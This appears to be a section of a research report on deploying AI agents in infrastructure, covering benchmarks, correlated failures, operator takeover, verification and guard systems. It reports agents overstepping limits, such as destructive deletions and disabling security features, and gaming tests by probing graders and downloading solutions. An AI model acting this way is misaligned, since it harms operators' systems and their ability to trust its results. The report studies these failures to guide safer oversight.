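Studies that count the damage agents cause find a good deal of it. In Incident-Arena, agents made setting changes that the task did not permit in 448 of 1,948 failed attempts, and most of these changes were in a different part of the system from the fault. In SRE-Marathon, up to 34.9% of one agent's actions fell outside the services its incident affected. With one of the two models, several agents left customers worse off than if nobody had intervened, and in the worst case about 50% more requests failed or ran slowly. No agent attempted an action that the rules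 expressly forbade, such as deleting the whole test environment.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents full administrator rights on 12 tasks and reviewed their commands. The review, which did not cover every action, flagged 27 of 16,511 commands. Three were destructive, including the deletion of live database copies, and two turned off a security feature across a seven-machine system to get around one troublesome rule. A subtler harm affected 13 of the 18 combinations of agent and model. The agents opened a damaged database to inspect it before copying its log of recent changes, and opening it could erase the records needed for recovery.

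Vague instructions make agents more likely to overstep. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), Ji, Zhang and colleagues wrote 32 versions of each of 69 routine jobs, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a test server. Some versions named the exact target, while others said something like "the old one" when several objects fit that description. Agents touched the wrong object or did more than the job required in 27% to 46% of all runs, or 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. When agents acted, they did the job safely 68% of the time if the target was named precisely, but only 9% of the time with the vaguest references.

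The agents did not become noticeably more careful when a mistake would do more harm. They acted in 65.5% of runs where the effects were contained and in 64.0% of runs where the same action would affect shared or live systems. Asking a question would often have solved the problem, but Claude Haiku 4.5 asked one in about 40% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in under 2%.

These were mostly small models run with confirmation prompts off, so the rates probably overstate the danger from a stronger model under supervision. But in Incident-Arena, the stronger models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 still made forbidden changes in a quarter to a third of their failures. The tasks usually don't force an agent to overstep. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that for 86% of their tasks, at least one run succeeded without exceeding its authority.

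User reports show how much damage agents' mistakes can do. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) classified nearly 60% of reported coding-agent incidents as high or critical in severity, and 31.1% involved lost data. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined reports of damaged or leaked files and found that 40% of cases were at least partly unrecoverable, counting only reports that made clear whether the user could recover. People rarely report an agent's harmless mistakes, so these percentages are likely higher than they would be for all mistakes.

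*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, sensibly recommends that operators give an agent more authority only after tests at that level show that it restores service with acceptable side effects. A good score on ITBench-AA might therefore justify letting an agent read a live system's logs, but not letting it change anything.

### Why an average success rate misleads

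If each result is independent of the others, an agent that succeeds on 95% of tasks has only about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of completing 20 in a row. At 64.3%, the best score on Incident-Arena, the chance of completing five in a row is 11%.

Researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This suits a programmer who can discard bad drafts. On a live system, a failed first attempt may already have deleted something. The stricter measure is pass^k (read "pass-hat-k"), which τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, introduced. It is the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds on task i with probability pᵢ, then

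pass^k = average of pᵢᵏ over all tasks

To estimate it, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no failure:

C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 9 successes in 10 attempts and k = 5, 126 of the 252 possible groups avoid the failure, so the estimate is 50%.

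The measure distinguishes between agents that have the same average success rate. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at every task, while another always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth. Both average 90%, but for k = 10, the first scores 35% and the second 90%. The second agent is much easier to use safely, because its operator can learn which task not to give it.

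InfraBench shows a similar gap. The best agent's average score was 89.2% with partial credit, but only 77.8% of its attempts were perfect. Together, the agents passed 91.5% of checks that the service worked, 80.9% of checks that the fix would last, and 38.9% of checks that they had cleaned up afterwards, though the cleanup checks came from just two tasks.

Even pass^k counts all failures equally. Suppose an incident the agent can't fix costs $10,000, because an engineer has to take over, and a deleted database costs $1 million. An agent that fixes 95% of incidents and hands over the rest costs an average of $500 per incident. One that fixes 97%, hands over 2% and deletes the database in 1% costs an average of $10,200. Small tests can't reliably distinguish these agents. InfraBench gave each agent 36 attempts, and by the rule of three, even a run with no destructive actions would be compatible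 with a true rate of up to about 8%.

### Agents on physical networks

Researchers have also tested agents on simulated electricity grids. In the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which the French grid operator RTE began in 2019, an agent controls a transmission grid in steps of five simulated minutes. It receives the load on each line and can rearrange connections at substations or adjust generators. A line that stays overloaded disconnects, which can start a cascade of further disconnections, and the run ends if the grid can no longer supply its customers.

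The usual baseline is an agent that does nothing. It can be hard to beat because grids have spare capacity and tolerate many disturbances without intervention. SRE-Marathon showed that agents can do worse than this baseline.

The 2020 competition tested agents outside routine operation in two tracks. In one, an opponent disconnected lines without warning, and in the other, the share of renewable power varied. A grid has far too many possible arrangements for an agent to try them all, so leading entries typically chose from a shortlist of actions that had worked well in training. A shortlist lets an agent act quickly, but it may not include the action needed in a situation unlike the agent's training. A grid company would therefore want scores for unfamiliar conditions reported separately from the average.

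Researchers are starting to test language models in similar ways. *Task-Aware Harness Provisioning for LLM Agents in Mission-Critical Infrastructure Operations* (2026) lists one benchmark for controlling traffic signals and another for maintaining industrial equipment. A fair test of a model that advises a grid operator would compare it with the same operator using the software that control rooms already have, rather than with doing nothing, which would be too weak a baseline. That software calculates what would overload if any one line failed.

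### Where copies differ from live systems

A test copy is smaller and simpler than the system it represents. The largest application in the catalogue shared by SREGym and SRE-Marathon has about 40 services, and researchers know which fault they put in. Ji and colleagues imitated some services because the real ones were too heavy to install for every run. Test copies also leave out coworkers who could tell an agent which "old" server someone meant. Their absence may make a test harder than real work.

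Laboratory tests are also short. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their permissions, stopped each run after five minutes and notes that it may miss failures that build up over days. An hour-long test would not have exposed Microsoft's gateway defect, which lay dormant for more than three months.

Some agents also look for the answers to the test. Of the 27 commands that Gao and colleagues flagged, 22 were attempts to find or inspect the grading system, and one agent downloaded the published solution. During the development of Incident-Arena, an agent ran its own code on the grading machine. Scores from a test that allows this may be too high, and the behaviour is also a warning about what an agent with broad access might do elsewhere.

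Models may behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. Researchers can remove obvious clues from the instructions and make the test copy of the computer system more realistic, but they can't be sure that no clues remain. An operator can partly check for such differences by starting an agent on live work with narrow permissions and comparing its logs with those from the laboratory.

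## Experiments on backup systems and human takeover

Even the best agents in those laboratory tests failed about a third of the hardest repairs, so an operator who uses one needs a way to catch its mistakes. The usual choices are a second system and a person who can take over. Experiments suggest that both help, but less than a simple calculation would predict.

### Two units and the beta-factor model

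Suppose a water plant has two dosing controllers and needs only one. If each fails in 1% of uses and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 uses.

Real units also suffer common-cause failures. A flood or a bad software update can disable both controllers at once. The beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers developed in the 1970s, allows for this by splitting each unit's failure probability p in two. A share β of failures comes from causes that disable both units together, and the rest strike each unit separately. Then

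P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 1% and β = 10%, the common part is 0.001 and the separate part is 0.000081. Both units fail together about once in 925 uses, about 11 times as often as if their failures were independent.

| Chance that one unit fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, β = 1% | Both fail, β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 925 |
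| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 990,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Common causes matter more when the units are more reliable. At β = 10%, adding a second unit makes total failure at most ten times rarer, however reliable that unit is. A third controller would hardly help, reducing the chance of total failure in the first row only from 1 in 925 to 1 in 999.

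Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from records of past failures, but nobody has such records for AI systems. The nearest substitute is experiments that measure how often separately built programs or models fail on the same input.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

An identical copy of a program contains the same bugs, so a software backup has to be written separately. In N-version programming, separately written versions of a program vote on the result. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports an experiment showing how often such versions can fail together.

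Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After passing 200 random tests, all 27 programs ran on the same million inputs. A 28th program, which had already run on several million cases, supplied the correct answers.

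Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. The students had not copied each other, since programs from both universities shared failures. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. Alternatively, ordinary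 testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

Voting still helped a great deal. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while the average group of three, voting by majority, failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average group would have failed on about one in a million.

### The dispute over the experiment

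Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped invent N-version programming, criticized the experiment, as did several of his former students. They argued that the experiment used classroom programmers, a casual process and too little testing, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA experiment in which programmers removed 82 faults before the programs were accepted, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

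Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results. They pointed out that the UCLA team had counted identical faults, but a voting system fails when versions fail on the same input, which different faults can also cause. Their students' programs had also failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had run the same analysis on 20 programs, written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and had also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

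The reply is one side's account, but its argument is more convincing. Avizienis may have been right that stricter methods reduce shared faults, but he offered no statistical test showing that they restore independence. Knight and Leveson also claimed less than their critics supposed. They concluded that independence did not hold for one problem and that calculations based on it may therefore overstate reliability, without concluding that backup versions are useless.

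### The same experiment with AI programmers

AI has made extra versions of a program easier to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents running 23 different models and had them write programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language or the agent did not reliably prevent this mistake.

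Majority voting by three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This comparison overstates the benefit of voting, because one program failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the 387. Without it, the average program would have failed about 173 times. Voting more clearly protects against such a program, since no group of three failed more than 419 times. However, the experiment covers only one problem, and the models may have seen its well-known specification in their training data.

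In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested whether programs written by twelve models failed independently on 224 programming-contest problems. Combining five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, they achieved 24% of the expected improvement. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed. Emergencies tend to produce extreme inputs too, so a plant's backup may be more likely to fail along with the main system during an emergency.

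### Wrong answers that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how similar models' mistakes are. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
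| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. If that pattern continues, two highly accurate models may back each other up less well than one would expect from their separate scores.

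These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they are not values of β. Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because question writers include tempting wrong answers that could mislead people too. And the models are now old. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in code, where stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. But they used a different measure and compared a few strong models with many weak ones, so it remains unclear whether today's best models are converging.

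Larger panels of models have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of effectively independent votes is

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of those items may have been open to interpretation, so some answers counted as wrong may only have been unpopular.

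Measuring how often pairs of models fail together can also underestimate how often all the models do. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, roughly two and a half times the rate implied by correlations between pairs. That result rests on 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a universal failure. Still, an operator with three backup models should count how often all three fail together, because a low correlation between each pair does not show that this is rare.

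### One AI checking another

A checker adds safety only when it catches a mistake that the first model made. If the two have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each err 1% of the time, a correlation of 0.1 between their errors makes a shared error about 11 times as likely as it would be if their errors were independent, which is similar to the effect of a β of 10%. A correlation of 0.26 makes it about 27 times as likely.

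*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs drawn from 15 models. Each pair judged the same true and false claims, and a shared error meant that both accepted a false one. With one method of reading the models' internal signals, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another method, shared errors rose slightly. The shared error rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a buyer would learn far more by measuring a particular pair than by checking that different companies made the two models. These models erred much more often than 1% of the time, and nobody knows whether the same correlations hold for rare errors.

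The test was also easier than real checking, because neither model was judging the other's work. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate less accurate models, since a judge that makes the same mistake marks it as correct. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that the problem extends to software security, where a model may fail to test for flaws that it would also miss when writing an attack. A second AI reviewer can therefore repeat the first one's mistake, as can a second person who approves a change after reading the same outdated page.

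### Many operators, few models

When many organisations rely on the same AI model, a single fault in it can affect all of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a small number of models now support applications in many sectors, so one fault can cause failures in several sectors at once. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes the same argument for finance with a mathematical model. In that model, faults largely average out as the number of firms grows if each firm runs its own AI, but a fault in a shared AI does not. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so they don't show how likely this is.

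When essential services share a model, a single fault can also leave them without outside help. A town whose water plant fails can sometimes draw on a neighbouring town's supply, but not if a faulty update to the shared model has stopped both plants.

Some researchers think the case against shared algorithms is overstated. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against relying on a quick comparison with farming, where planting a single crop risks losing the whole harvest. They mostly discuss decisions about people, such as hiring, where a single shared algorithm could shut some applicants out completely, but part of their caution applies to infrastructure. Suppose ten plants can share a model that fails on one day in 1,000, or use ten different models that each fail on one day in 100. The shared model causes a tenth as many plant failures, but when it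 fails, all ten plants fail at once. It is the better choice only if the region can cope with losing every plant for a day.

### Making a backup different in kind

The experiments suggest that a backup should differ from the main system in more than who made it. Two models from different companies may still depend on the same fouled sensor or run in the same data centre. A backup for an AI dosing controller could follow a fixed rule on a computer at the plant and have its own sensor, like the pool shut-off. It would probably dose less precisely, but it would share few of the AI's likely faults.

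Operators can also detect errors by comparing the outputs of two different systems, without trusting either one. Knight and Leveson describe two examples from the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when the outputs of two programs differed. This method catches any error that only one program makes, but it causes extra stops. With two units that each fail 1% of the time and a β of 10%, exactly one fails in about 1.8% of uses, causing a stop each time. That may be acceptable for a train, but not for a service whose interruption causes harm.

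Before relying on a main system and its backup, engineers can run both on the same difficult cases and count how often they fail together. A short test with no joint failures proves little, because by the rule of three, zero failures in n independent cases gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the joint failure rate.

### Bainbridge's argument about people

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can make the job harder for the human operator who serves as its backup. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the rare situations that its designers could not handle. Dealing with those takes practice, which the routine work used to provide. An operator who only watches also has less sense of what the plant has been doing, and has to work that out during an emergency. The problem could go unnoticed in early automated plants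 because their operators had learned the work by hand.

A more reliable AI controller can improve safety less than expected if operators get less practice at handling its failures. Suppose a plant's AI controller fails once in 1,000 uses and the operator, who gets regular practice, mishandles 10% of those failures. Harm then occurs once in 10,000 uses. Now suppose an improved AI fails only once in 10,000 uses, but the operator rarely practises and mishandles half of the failures. Harm then occurs once in 20,000 uses, so an AI that is ten times more reliable has made the plant only twice as safe.

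The 50% is invented, and Bainbridge's argument does not say how fast skills fade. Studies of pilots, drivers and doctors give some idea.

### Airline pilots

Casner, Geven and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much of the automation they could use. With all the automation off, pilots had to fly by hand and track the aircraft's position themselves.

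*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating that mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work". How well pilots kept these mental skills seemed to depend on how closely they followed the flight while the automation was in control.

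The study tested only sixteen pilots, and it did not test them before they began using automation, so it can't show directly how much skill each one had lost. The distinction between manual and mental skills is still useful. An operator at a water plant probably won't forget how to turn a valve, but may struggle to work out which valve to turn and how far.

### Drivers taking back control

Research on partly automated cars covers far more people, but a narrower question. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself until it meets something it can't handle, and researchers time the driver's response. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies.

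Drivers responded faster if they were not holding a device or looking at something else, and if they had been through a takeover earlier in the experiment. A sound or vibration worked better than a visual warning or no warning. Drivers also responded faster in more urgent situations, but a fast response can be a bad one, so this is not a reason to warn them late. In a separate analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, takeover alerts were associated with 64.7% shorter takeover times.

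Martens and Zhang (2020) name two limits of the 129-study analysis in their slides, *Transition from automated to manual driving*. The analysis measured how fast drivers took over, not how well, and it used each study's average, which hides the slowest people. Suppose 95 of 100 plant operators take over in 2 minutes and the other five need 20. The average is 2.9 minutes, which seems safe if the plant can run untended for 10 minutes, but five of the 100 operators would take over too late.

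The times themselves don't transfer to control rooms. A driver can often see the hazard, while a plant operator may first have to work out which of several hundred readings is wrong. One person may also have to answer many calls at once, as Waymo's remote staff did during San Francisco's power cut.

### Doctors who had used AI

Medicine provides the most direct test of what happens when people stop using an AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancer, and AI systems can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. In a 2025 study described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced such a system. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795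 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

The drop is large for such a short period, but the study did not randomly assign doctors or patients. The later patients may have had fewer growths, or something else at the centres may have changed. The review found no other study that directly tested for lost skill.

A later Norwegian trial looked for the effect and did not find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

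| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group had changed significantly from the first period to the last. But the trial was too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last period. Everyone also went through the periods in the same order, so growing experience could have hidden some loss of skill.

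AI may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) linked training with AI to better performance later, but the study followed only six doctors.

These studies show that a few months of using AI might weaken a skill, but not that it usually does. They also test a mild form of automation, since the doctors still carried out every procedure. Operators who hand over a whole task get less practice than these doctors did.

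### What helps a person take over

Regular manual operation is the obvious remedy. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A simulator is safer, but its designers can include only the faults they have thought of. The results from pilots suggest that operators should practise thinking through problems as well as using the controls. For example, they could work out a chlorine dose from the water flow and a laboratory test before they see what the AI recommends. This would not put the water supply at risk, and a record of their answers would show whether their judgement was getting worse.

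An alarm should make a sound or vibrate, and its message should identify what the AI has stopped doing. "Dosing has stopped, last safe setting 2 milligrams per litre" gives an operator a starting point that "controller fault" does not.

Designers can also give people more time to take over. Suppose a storage tank holds six hours of supply and its operators need up to 40 minutes to notice a fault, find the cause and start dosing by hand. The town has a wide margin. If the utility then keeps only half an hour's supply because the AI predicts demand well, the slowest operators will not take over in time.

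## Mathematical proof and simple guard systems

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, that a system meets a written specification. It can cover every situation that might arise, while tests of backup systems and operators can cover only some of them.

The specification states precisely what must always be true, such as "the water in the tank never rises above 4.8 metres". The proof also needs a model, a mathematical description of the system and whatever it depends on. For a water tank, the model might include the controller's code, the processor that runs it and the fastest rate at which the pumps can fill the tank. The proof is a chain of logical steps from the model to the specification. It holds "for all inputs", meaning every input the model allows, so if the model assumes a working level sensor, the proof doesn't cover a broken one.

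### Proving a limit for one neuron

A neural network is a large number of small calculations, called neurons, that feed into one another. Suppose a neuron receives two sensor readings, a and b, and computes

y = max(0, 2a − b)

The max replaces any negative result with zero. Suppose also that a is always between 0.9 and 1.1, b is between 0.4 and 0.6, and y must never exceed 2.

Testing can't cover every pair of readings because there are infinitely many, but a proof needs only the extremes. The output y is largest when a is as large as possible and b is as small as possible, which gives 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8. It is smallest in the opposite case, which gives 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2. So y always lies between 1.2 and 1.8 and can't exceed 2.

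### Why the bounds loosen in larger networks

We can add a second neuron, x = max(0, a + b), which lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and make the network's output z = y − x. A program that uses only the ranges of y and x has to allow for the largest y occurring with the smallest x, so it calculates that z lies between −0.5 and 0.5. But those two values can't occur together, because y is largest when a is 1.1 and x is smallest when a is 0.9. For these inputs z equals a − 2b, so its true range is −0.3 to 0.3. If the limit on z were 0.4, the network would be safe but this method couldn't prove it.

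The slack compounds with each layer. In this example, the calculated range is five-thirds as wide as the true one. If each of ten layers stretched the range by the same factor, the final range would be about 165 times as wide as the true one, too wide to be useful.

One of the two main remedies is for the verification program to track how each value depends on the inputs, carrying the expression a − 2b forward instead of two separate ranges. This is exact as long as every neuron's result stays positive. When a neuron might give either zero or a positive number, the program has to approximate, which makes the bounds somewhat loose again.

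They can also split the inputs. Halving the ranges of a and b makes four smaller boxes, and applying the crude method to each box gives an overall range of −0.4 to 0.4, just enough to prove the limit. But the number of boxes doubles with each input halved, so halving 22 inputs makes about 4.2 million boxes. The best programs therefore split only where the bounds are still too loose, a method called branch and bound.

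### From 300 neurons to 138 million parameters

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a program that could verify neural networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. They tested it on an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too big for some aircraft computers, so engineers had trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each had 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Reluplex proved many of the required properties and found counterexamples to others, but some checks took days and others never finished.

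Those networks are now a basic test for verification tools. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for thirteen tools, which had just under two minutes for each question about the collision-avoidance networks. The table shows the current range of entries. A parameter is an adjustable number set by training, such as the 2 in 2a − b.

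| Network's task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Setting the output of power stations | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 |
| Recognising images with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Recognising images with VGG-16, a design from 2014 | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The second-place tool settled 3,108. Two researchers had built it in two months, mostly by instructing an AI model to write it.

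Network size is a poor guide to what these results mean for infrastructure. In some of the questions about the 138-million-parameter network, only one pixel could vary. The transformers, the type of network behind language models, had two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make proof easier. Language models have billions of parameters or more, and nobody knows how to express "gives sound advice about a pump" as a range of numbers.

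The power-station networks are closer to this report's subject. Grid operators regularly solve a heavy calculation to decide how much each power station should produce, and a neural network can approximate the answer much faster. The competition asked whether such a network's answers could ever break the grid's rules by more than a set tolerance. For example, no line may carry more than its limit, and the power flowing into each junction must equal the power flowing out. Such proofs are useful, but the network's designers note that the variations in demand they allowed do not exactly match physical laws, so a proof could cover impossible situations and miss some real ones.

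Making networks easier to verify also lowers their performance. One image network trained for this purpose labelled 57% of a standard set of small photographs correctly. For only 35% of the set could α,β-CROWN prove that the label would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to about 3%.

Verification tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 results from one established tool and 58 from another that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with one from the winning tool. A false proof is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but real processors round numbers, so a network very close to a limit might cross it in use.

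### A guard for a water tank

An operator who can't prove that an AI controller is safe may be able to prove something about the equipment around it. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller normally runs the plant and a simple controller serves as a backup. The simple controller performs less well, but engineers understand it thoroughly. A small piece of decision logic monitors the plant and switches to the simple controller before the plant reaches a state in which that controller could no longer keep it safe. Engineers have to verify only the simple controller and the switch. Sha cited the Boeing 777, whose flight computers had a sophisticated new set of control rules, backed up by rules based on those of the older 747.

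The decision logic and simple controller together make a guard. For a water tank, the whole guard can be one rule. Suppose the tank overflows above 4.8 metres, the water rises at most 0.1 metres a minute, and the inlet valve takes 2 minutes to close. The water can rise up to 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 metres while the valve closes, so the guard must start closing it by the time the level reaches 4.8 − 0.2 = 4.6 metres.

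The proof has three steps. Before the guard acts, the water level is below 4.6 metres. During the next two minutes it rises by at most 0.2 metres. After that no water comes in, so the level never passes 4.8 metres. The proof doesn't depend on the AI's commands, so it holds even if the AI is faulty or under an attacker's control, provided the AI can't reopen the valve or alter the guard.

Real equipment needs more margin. If the guard reads the level only once a minute, the water may rise another 0.1 metres before the guard reacts. The sensor may also be wrong by 0.05 metres. To allow for both, the guard has to act at 4.45 metres. In a tank with a floor area of 500 square metres, the extra 0.15 metres of margin reduces storage by 75 cubic metres.

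The proof applies only while all its assumptions are true. The following cases show what would happen if something at the plant changed but the guard still acted at 4.6 metres.

| What changed | Highest level the water could reach |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8 m |
| The sensor reads 0.1 m too low | 4.9 m |
| The valve wears and takes 4 minutes to close | 5.0 m |
| A second pump doubles the inflow | 5.0 m |

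None of these is a software fault, and a maintenance crew could cause the last one without knowing that the guard existed. Staff should therefore check the numbers a guard is based on after any change to the plant. Timing the valve once a month is an easy test.

A guard also covers only the hazard its designers chose. The overflow guard would not have stopped the chlorine accident at the German hotel, which called for a limit on the dose, and it does not keep the tank from running dry. A plant needs a guard for each hazard, and the guards' actions can conflict. Closing the inlet valve prevents an overflow, but if the valve stays shut for a day, the town has no water. Sha's design handles this better than a plain shut-off because the simple controller keeps running the plant. It might open the valve whenever the level falls below 2 metres and close it when the level rises above 4.

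AI agents that manage software can have guards too, but a list of forbidden commands is a weak guard. An agent that can't delete a database may still be able to destroy its contents by overwriting them with blank records. A better guard limits what can happen to the data, whatever command the agent issues. One example is a rule that nobody can erase a backup for 30 days, which is simple enough for engineers to verify.

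### Guards in service

In 2018 Google gave an AI system direct control of cooling in several of its data centres, as Gamble and Gao describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud received readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how various combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system ruled out actions whose effects it could not predict confidently, then chose the combination that would save the most energy within limits set by the operators. The data centre's own control system checked the instructions against a separate set of limits before carrying them out. Staff could switch the AI off at any time, and the fixed rules that had previously run the cooling would take over.

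Energy savings grew from about 12% at launch to about 30% after about nine months, so the AI was still useful within its limits. Google published no mathematical proof and didn't report how often the local checks rejected an instruction. Cooling is also a favourable case because temperatures change over minutes and a working set of fixed rules already existed.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports live trials of the approach at two commercial sites outside Google's own buildings. The AI controller had to stay within the sites' operating limits, and it cut energy use by about 9% at one site and about 13% at the other.

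Guards can protect against human error in the same way. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with a system that continually calculates whether the aircraft could still avoid the ground by rolling level and pulling up hard. At the last moment when this maneuver would still work, the system takes control from the pilot and performs it. The calculation is similar to the tank's, but uses a faster and more complicated model. Acting as late as possible matters because pilots would switch off a guard that kept interrupting ordinary low flying.

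The same design appears in current research plans. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British government research programme, describes automated systems made of "a main controller, runtime monitor, and backup controller" that engineers would certify as a whole. Possible uses include energy, transport and water treatment.

### seL4 and the 123 libraries

A guard that passed every check on paper will still fail if the operating system under it crashes. Proving ordinary software correct used to take so much work that hardly anyone did it. The best-known success is seL4, the core of an operating system, which keeps programs on the same machine from interfering with one another. Gerwin Klein and colleagues finished the proof in 2009. It took about 20 person-years for only 8,700 lines of code, though about nine of those went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse.

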